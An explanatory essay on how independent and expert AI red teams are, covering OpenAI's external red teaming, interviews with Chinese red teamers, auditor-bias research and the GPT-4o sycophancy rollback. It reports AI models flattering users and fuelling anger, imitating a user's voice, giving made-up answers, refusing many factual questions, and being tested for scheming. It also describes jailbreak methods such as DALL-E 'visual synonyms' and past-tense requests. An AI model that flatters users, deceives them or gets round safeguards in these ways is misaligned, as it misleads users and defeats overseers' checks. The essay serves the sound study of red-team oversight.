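# Independence and expertise in AI red teams

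## What is an AI red team, and what makes one independent?

An AI red team is a group of people, sometimes using AI tools, whose job is to find flaws in an AI system by attacking or probing it. A flaw is any behaviour or weakness that could cause harm, with or without an attacker. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes flaws of both kinds found by outside testers working with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexual content with "visual synonyms", requests for something that merely looks like the forbidden thing. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked.

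Official definitions disagree about the developer's role. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured search for flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a developer's own staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a legal requirement to "red-team" means little while the term is so loosely defined, and adds that red teaming is only one phase of testing. Ahmad and colleagues, like most people in the field, use the wider sense and count in-house teams as red teams.

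The name "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the original practice, because most AI red teams attack a model that already exists, whereas military red teams questioned the assumptions behind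 a plan before anyone acted on it.

### How a test runs

Suppose a developer has built an assistant that answers hospital pharmacists' questions about medicines, and wants to know whether the assistant could lead to a patient receiving a dangerous dose. Finding that out is the red team's objective. A good objective is tied to a decision, such as whether to release the product in March.

The threat model comes next. It is a statement of who might cause or suffer harm, by what route, and with what resources. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One threat model for the assistant is a tired pharmacist who types milligrams instead of micrograms. Another is an outsider who plants false text in a document the assistant will read. These need quite different tests, and probably different testers.

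A red team's scope is what it is asked and allowed to test, which might be only the model or also a hospital record system connected to it. In computer security, the host and the red team normally agree on the scope beforehand, along with a timetable for disclosing and fixing any problems the team finds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares the two fields, finds that AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment to coordination.

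Access means what the team can see and use, from the public product to model internals, records and staff. Every level has a drawback. Testing an early version without safeguards helps show what the model can do, but not reliably how the finished product will behave. Testing the released product shows what users encounter, but they are already exposed to any flaws the team finds. The interface also matters. A programming interface lets testers run many queries by script, while a chat window keeps them close to what a user would experience.

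Testers may then write their attacks by hand, have another model generate them, or combine the two, with people writing the first examples and a model generating more from them. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, and fixed topics and threat models when it wants a more structured test.

For scoring, OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt, the output, the category of harm, a severity level, and their reasons for choosing that level. Justifying the level can be hard because it may require specialist knowledge, such as whether a given dose would hurt a child of a given weight, which a security engineer probably doesn't have.

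The findings go into a report, and the developer can turn some of them into automated tests to run on later versions. The developer then decides whether to fix the flaw, restrict the product, delay it, or release it anyway. In the DALL-E case, OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. Majumdar and colleagues say organisations should also check that a fix has not created new problems. They argue that red teaming is just a performance without that kind of follow-through.

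Much of a red team's scope is set before testing starts. At OpenAI, internal staff generally make the first choices about which areas to test, because they know the early results and expect certain capabilities. Outsiders then refine or widen the list. This division of labour is sensible, but a team made up entirely of outsiders can still spend weeks testing mainly what the developer had already thought of.

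### Who does the testing

An internal team is a red team employed by the developer. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, says that people who evaluate their own organisation have better access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving.

A contracted team consists of outsiders whom the developer selects, pays and directs. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with two people at outsourcing firms that test other companies' generative AI. Both described the work as simulating attacks to detect technical risks, which is narrower than looking for every way a system might do harm.

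A third-party team also comes from outside, but it sets its own questions and controls its own conclusions. Much "external" testing lacks that independence. For example, OpenAI picks its external red teamers, decides what access they get and writes their instructions, so they are more like a contracted team than a third party, whoever their regular employer is.

Governments also test AI models. Spring and Bawa describe TRAINS, a US taskforce set up to test advanced models for national security and public safety risks, with CISA supplying cybersecurity expertise. Some red teaming is open to the public, through prize challenges or organised events. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one such exercise, which its organisers designed partly to catch harms that users would name but developers' categories leave out.

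### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who check critical software had to work out what "independent" means long before AI developers did. Their practice, independent verification and validation, has an organisation other than the builder check that software meets its specification and does the job its users need. NASA set up a programme for it in 1993, after the Challenger accident report and recommendations from the National Research Council. The engineering body IEEE (2005), in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, splits independence into three parts, and NASA uses the same three in its own software assurance standard. (IEEE (2025) has since issued a newer edition.)

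A red team has managerial independence when it belongs to a separate organisation and chooses which parts of the system to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. It can also report its findings without the developer's prior approval.

Financial independence concerns who controls the budget. NASA asks that money be available for the checkers to finish their work and that nobody use it to pressure them, but it does not insist that they control the budget themselves. On this view, the source of the money matters less than who can cut it off.

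Technical independence means that the checkers use their own methods and assumptions. They took no part in building the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem. IEEE also wants them to have their own tools, or at least to test any shared tool first, since a fault in it could hide the same error from both the developers and the checkers.

IEEE then grades five common arrangements as rigorous, conditional or minimal on each of the three parts of independence. "Classical" checking by a separate organisation rates as rigorous on all three, while checking by the developer's own staff is conditional at best. The grades involve some judgement. In the "modified" form, one lead contractor manages both the development and the checking, but IEEE still rates technical and financial independence as rigorous. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National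 Academies review of Space Shuttle software, is more critical of a similar arrangement because the checkers took their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.

AI red teams can be graded in a similar way. The grades below are rough estimates for the typical case, and the terms of a particular agreement can change any of them.

| Kind of team | Managerial | Financial | Technical |
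|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Low | Low | Low to partial |
| Contracted | Low | Low | Partial; higher if the team brings its own methods |
| Third-party | High | Varies with the funder | High |
| Government | High | High | Partial to high |
| Open to the public | Depends on the organiser | Depends on the organiser | Usually high, within the tasks set |

A team can have one kind of independence and lack another. For example, a security firm that a developer hires to attack its new model has good technical independence, because its engineers didn't help build the model and they bring their own attack tools. But the developer chooses the target, reads the report first and decides whether to hire the firm again. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but the programme funded part of the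 office's checks on it.

A recent AI case is harder to classify. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. METR looks like a third-party team because, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for such work, although companies do give it access and free use of their models. However, METR had received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Under NASA's standard, checkers should be able to report to programme management without restrictions, for example without needing the developer's approval. Publishing differs from reporting to management, but the worry is much the same, and METR evidently saw this, since it disclosed the arrangement in a note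 at the top of the post.

Outside assessors can also lack technical independence. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. The training was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. They could criticise the experiment and recommend changes, but OpenAI ran it.

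"External" is therefore a weak description of a tester, and developers now use the word often. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. In September OpenAI published the areas and principles it wants outside assessors to follow, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one of them is time to fix findings before publication. There can be good safety reasons for this delay, but it gives the developer a say over when the public learns of a flaw, which is a managerial matter. Some developers have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside the company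 with access to non-public systems or records. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than its chief executive had suggested.

### Expertise and diversity

An independent red team may still lack the expertise to find problems. Technical experts know how models and computer systems fail and how to break them. Subject specialists, such as doctors or biologists, can tell whether an answer is dangerous in their field. Lawyers recognise when an output or a use would break the law or infringe someone's rights. Social scientists study how people and institutions actually use a system, and who is worse off because of it. People with lived expertise have been through the situation in question, such as patients who have had to rely on a machine's advice, and may notice harms that no professional training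 covers.

A team that mixes such people is diverse, meaning that its members think differently from one another. Diversity is easy to confuse with independence, which concerns who can influence the team. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, treats the two separately. One condition bars AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators and from making payment depend on the evaluators' findings. Another asks companies to bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and to let them make their disagreements known.

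A red team can have independence without a range of expertise, or the reverse. Imagine that six security researchers from one university department, funded by a charity, test the pharmacy assistant. They may publish whatever they like, but they may never think to ask about doses for newborns. Now imagine that the developer recruits a children's nurse, a lawyer, a linguist and a hacker, and keeps the right to edit their report. The nurse asks about newborns in the first hour, but the developer decides whether the answer is published.

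Technical independence is the kind of independence closest to diversity, because IEEE values it for the "fresh viewpoint" it brings. But it only requires the team to differ from the developer, so the team's members may still all think alike. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues for public red teaming by making several complaints about in-house teams: they know too much about the system to test it blind, they favour the developer's own categories of harm, and their members are too alike. Bringing in outsiders could help with the first two problems, but it helps with the third only if the outsiders differ from each other.

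## Why do people close to the developer miss flaws?

Suppose that when a pharmacist leaves out a patient's weight, the pharmacy assistant calculates the dose for a 70-kilogram adult without saying so. That dose could kill a newborn. The flaw will be fixed only if it falls within the red team's scope, a tester notices it, judges it serious and reports it, and someone with authority acts on the report. Closeness to the developer can prevent any of these five steps.

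Much of the direct evidence about AI red teams comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Some were internal testers, or engineers who tested their company's product alongside their main job. Others worked at outsourcing firms or universities. The researchers found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recruit others they knew.

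The sample is small, and people who recruit their acquaintances tend to bring in people like themselves. The interviewees' average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women. Most of the incidents below rest on one person's account. The interviews can show how a flaw gets lost, but not how often, or whether teams further from the developer lose fewer. Researchers rely on interviews partly because they have trouble getting into companies to observe red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews in three languages, gives this as a reason for its method.

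### Setting the scope

A developer's staff share assumptions about who will use the product and for what. If everyone who worked on the pharmacy assistant had adult wards in mind, nobody may think to test cases involving newborns. The assumption is hard for them to spot because the product, its documentation and the test plan are all based on it.

Few of the red teamers in *Organization Matters* used research on real users to decide what counted as harm. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers, another said people who easily believe others, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

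Sometimes the scope of a test is so narrow that the testers' own assumptions hardly matter. One interviewee worked for a large social media platform whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. His team of four received a list of keywords, divided it up and checked whether the system used the words. They met to coordinate, he said, but their discussions never went beyond the list. A comment that mocks a bereaved user would pass this test if it contained none of the listed words.

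An outsider can inherit the same limits. A government project brought in a risk-management expert to test its chatbot and gave him a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. His job was to write prompts that might make the chatbot repeat them.

Some companies look for and fix only as much as they must to stay out of trouble with regulators, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy." An engineer at an online retailer said her company put shareholders first and aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. The company knew it was doing less than it could, so shared assumptions don't explain a case like this.

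### Noticing

Suppose a red team's scope includes questions with missing data. An engineer who built the dosing assistant asks for a dose without giving the patient's weight, and the assistant gives one for a 70-kilogram adult. The answer looks normal to the engineer, who recognises the default setting. A children's nurse would notice that the dose is many times too large for a child.

A university researcher in *Organization Matters* said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs in the training, fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. An in-house tester admitting to this would be stronger evidence, but people are rarely well placed to report what they failed to notice.

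Knowing about the defences can also lead a red team to rule out attacks without trying them. The risk-management expert said his manager had told the team to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. The engineers may have done so, but a red team that assumes they did doesn't test the fixes. Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational inertia" for cases like these, where a team finds little because of its habits and surroundings, even though the system may be no safer.

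In several of the companies, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. One safety researcher's working day included planning attacks and sending other departments suggestions for improvement. This is efficient, but everyone on such a team may already know the system's defences when they test it.

### Judging severity

A tester who notices the 70-kilogram default weight still has to decide how serious the problem is. If their colleagues hope to release in March, the tester may find it comforting to think that pharmacists always enter the weight, and that may be true. When a judgement is this ambiguous, people's interests can sway them without their knowing it.

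The most useful evidence on this question comes from accounting. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company chooses and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most auditors who go easy on a client read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour and sincerely believe their conclusions, rather than acting corruptly.

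The article also offers a hypothesis about how small concessions could have grown until the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. One year, an auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes just past the edge, and objecting would mean admitting last year's mistake. By the fourth year, auditor and client are actively covering up what they did. Nobody observed this happening, but a red team that tests version after version of one product could go the same way, because a tester who rated the default "low" in March can't rate it "high" in June without some embarrassment.

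Three of the four authors, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, later tested the basic claim about bias in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who were told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, even though nobody's pay or job depended on the answer.

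The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. But the participants had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The researchers also varied whether the auditors gave their own valuation before or after judging the company's figures, and the order made no difference. This suggests that having testers write down a severity rating before they see the developer's may not solve the problem.

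A second experiment tested whether people can put such a bias aside when they are paid to. 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. The advisers also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter saw, and they earned a bonus if it was close to the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

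The advisers' bias did not differ significantly whether they earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, bias did not differ significantly between advisers who had got to know their clients and those who had never met them. Having a side was enough to bias them. However, each experiment spread 56 advisers over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of conversation is also a poor test of how years in the same office affect people's judgment.

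Expert witnesses show a similar bias. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers misled them about which side they were working for. Those who believed it was the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed it was the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, point out that the effect was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring tools. A red team may likewise have more room for bias if its severity levels are vaguely worded.

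Otzipka and Volbert's own results are more mixed. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a statement alleging child sexual abuse, on behalf of the defence, lawyers supporting the prosecution, or the court. Overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those on the prosecution's side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not help. Two red-team testers might similarly both rate a flaw "medium" while one lists mainly reasons why it would never occur in practice.

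Some of the bias may also exist before testers are hired. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that records of real cases can show that experts favour one side, but not why. If an AI company tends to attract testers who already trust its products, moving them into a separate organisation would not remove that bias.

### Reporting

A tester who thinks a flaw is serious may still keep quiet about it, or never get the chance to document it. Late testing makes both more likely. Eleven of the interviewees in *Organization Matters* described red teaming that began only after the developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch, and colleagues will know which tester reported it.

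Ren and colleagues call the pushback "organizational resistance". One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the engineers defending the system (the "blue team") win, because it would save a lot of trouble later.

Another tester's team was attacking weather-prediction software. They got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI and generated fake disaster reports. The leaders liked the fake reports at first and thought they might work as social media promotion. But the team could also break into the underlying systems, and the defenders, known as the blue team, had no way to fix that. The leaders were furious. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The leaders ordered a halt to the attacks, so the team could not find and report any further flaws.

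Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms. They had no career at the developer to protect, but like in-house staff, they could be told to stop.

Rank also matters, because few junior testers are confident enough to insist that a senior engineer's design is unsafe. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Elsewhere, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

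Two university researchers said that researchers like them often take findings directly to the models' regulators, which the companies tended to avoid. The researchers also had no product to launch, so they differed from in-house teams in more than their freedom to report. Some in-house teams do deliver bad news. At a company with an app for trying on clothes and make-up, staff had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

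### Acting on the report

Reporting a problem to the right people may not be enough. Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group was responsible for keeping the firm's auditors accurate and independent. According to Moore and colleagues' 2006 article, the most senior people in the firm overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made a similar decision when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update.

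Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the update on a small number of users and had in-house experts talk to the model at length. The experts were experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour. OpenAI lists their sessions separately from red teaming, but the experts were also looking for problems the other tests might miss. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the test results and the user trial and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

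Some earlier checks had already missed the flaw, which was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its own rules discouraged the behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but sycophancy can also occur with users who mean no harm. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process. OpenAI writes that some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

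*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account of that last detail, drawing on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. If so, part of the company had identified the problem before release. The reporters also found that trial users were more likely to return to the new version daily, which mattered a great deal to the product team. Both accounts agree that the favourable numbers outweighed the experts' doubts.

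Outside testers might not have prevented this. They could have reported the same unease, and OpenAI could have overruled them too, unless they had the power to delay the release or publish their findings. OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

### Telling insiders to attack

A developer could tell some of its insiders to argue that the product is unsafe. The Catholic Church similarly began having a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood in 1587. Experiments suggest that an assigned critic has less effect on colleagues than a sincere one.

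The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two such experiments. She describes the earlier one in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People sat in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get, not knowing that the experimenters had written all the messages they received. The participants all favoured a low sum, but some saw messages from a group member who argued for a high one. Some of them believed that this was the person's real opinion, while others saw the same arguments but believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Those who thought the dissent was sincere went on to think about both sides of the case, while those who thought it was assigned produced more thoughts in defence of the view they already held.

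In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if everybody knew her real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with one member secretly typing from a script. In one version, the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, but this didn't help. Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter had no assigned role.

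Other researchers have found assigned critics more useful, at least up to a point. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups were less inclined to stick with a losing course of action when they had a devil's advocate and their members also disagreed to begin with. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who heard none. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than no critic, and more useful in a group that already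 disagrees.

Nemeth's experiments measured the effect on listeners, so they don't show whether people who attack on instruction find fewer flaws. Unlike a devil's advocate, a red teamer can also give colleagues a prompt to run for themselves. If the assistant recommends an adult dose for a newborn, they can see that whether or not they think the tester is sincere. The experiments are more relevant when a tester has only an argument, for example that the scope is too narrow or that the model feels off.

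### What insiders know

Insiders have an advantage because they often know where a system is weakest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their 2006 article that the people with the strongest interest in a matter also tend to have the most relevant expertise. Insiders partly succeeded in the GPT-4o episode, when OpenAI's own model designers sensed a problem that the automated tests missed and that trial users seemed to enjoy.

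Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had noticed a related danger years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. When she tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

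Insiders also know what has changed since the last version. OpenAI believes one likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Someone who knew about the signal could have predicted the problem and tested for it directly. Outside testers with only a chat window would have had to find it by chance, although ChatGPT's users did so within a weekend.

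Other flaws are much harder to find by chance. The engineer who wrote the pharmacy assistant's default weight of 70 kilograms could point to it in a minute if somebody asked what the assistant does when a question omits the patient's weight. An outside team might send hundreds of questions before one happened to omit it.

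## How much does independence change what is found?

Insiders may overlook or bury flaws, but they also know where to look, so a more independent team might not report more flaws. The best way to find out would be to pick some products at random for independent testing and leave the rest with the usual testers. Economists have run this kind of experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

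### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. A typical plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and send the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

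These safeguards weren't working. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

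Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, much as some people now propose paying AI evaluators. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

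The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of these plants too. For particulates, such as soot, the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' particulate readings, 73%, were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

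Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

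About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The size of the drop is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

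The trial doesn't show how much of this came from changing who paid. Plants under the new system also lost the power to choose their auditor, the fee nearly doubled, and someone checked the work. Two comparisons hint at which of these changes mattered, though the researchers did not randomise either. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent re-check, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked there too.

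Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. A flat fee does little good if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor. Random assignment also does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. If so, an AI developer that paid its red team through a neutral fund, but still chose the team and let nobody check the team's work, might see little improvement.

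A bigger difference between the two cases is that a red team has to work out what to look for. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and standard ways to measure them, so they mostly needed a reason to measure properly and report the result. The trial is strong evidence that independence, together with checks and decent pay, can make people report more honestly, but much weaker evidence that independent people notice more.

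### Company-funded medical studies

Medicine offers evidence from many more studies, though without random assignment. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

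In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common in company-funded studies than in other studies. If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-funded ones would.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
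| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from inadequate blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

Company-funded studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias these checks don't detect. It could come from the choice of question. For example, a company might compare its new drug with a weak competitor in an otherwise excellent trial. A red team's report could likewise describe careful methods but leave out the tests most likely to embarrass the developer.

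A more innocent explanation for part of the difference is that companies may put their money into products they have good reason to think will work. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

The row on harms is the most relevant to red teaming but also the least informative, because it rests on four papers and its interval is wide enough to include a large bias in either direction. The last row shows that the conclusions of company-funded studies were less likely to match their results, which is a good reason to read a red team's individual findings as well as its summary.

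### What developers and outsiders publish about AI

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what AI developers and outsiders publish. It covered 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It included evaluations of any type, not just red teaming.

They looked for seven kinds of social impact:

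- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- differences in how well a model works for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They scored each source from 0 to 3 for detail. A source that didn't mention an impact got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2. To get 3, a source had to give enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

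Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' scored 2.64, but these averages overstate the difference. Each release report was scored on all seven impacts, with a zero for every one it left out, whereas the counts in the paper's appendix suggest that outsiders' work was scored only on the impacts it covered. Developers left out about two-thirds of the possible impacts. If only the impacts they covered are counted, a rough calculation from the same tables puts their average at about 1.7, which would remove about half of the gap.

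The two sets of documents also had different purposes. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside research on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers. An academic paper entirely about bias will naturally explain its methods better than a paragraph on bias in a product announcement. The scores measure how much detail a source gave, not the quality of the test.

Still, the two groups covered different things. Outsiders gave the most thorough accounts of bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, and roughly half of the outside results that Reuel and colleagues recorded were about sensitive content. None of the outside results were about the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Outsiders can't learn much about those conditions by questioning a model, and only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned them.

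Developers are also the only ones who can say authoritatively where their training data came from, what a model cost and what infrastructure it runs on. Even a fully independent team needs their help to fill these gaps. Outsiders can estimate a model's carbon emissions, but they need to know how much computing power the developer used and where. One person interviewed for the study complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center."

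Some developers used to publish more than they do now. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and some explained why. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies didn't report on environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad.

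Developers may still be running the tests. A company could score zero because it ran no test, because it left out bad results, or because nobody wrote up dull ones. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet release reports from those two companies averaged only about 1.3 out of 3 on that topic. If the interviewee is right, the companies do far more testing than they publish.

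The figures therefore measure what the public can learn, not which group finds more flaws. An unpublished test can still lead to a fix, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the pharmacy assistant learns nothing from that test.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests, which compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's own models.

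The Claude models did best when a user tried to talk them out of instructions from whoever had set up the system. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. One simple jailbreak put a harmful request in the past tense. Both Claude models answered when asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

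The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions meant to provoke made-up answers. OpenAI's two reasoning models refused less often but gave more made-up answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming (roughly, deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim) and found the lowest rates in o3 and Sonnet 4.

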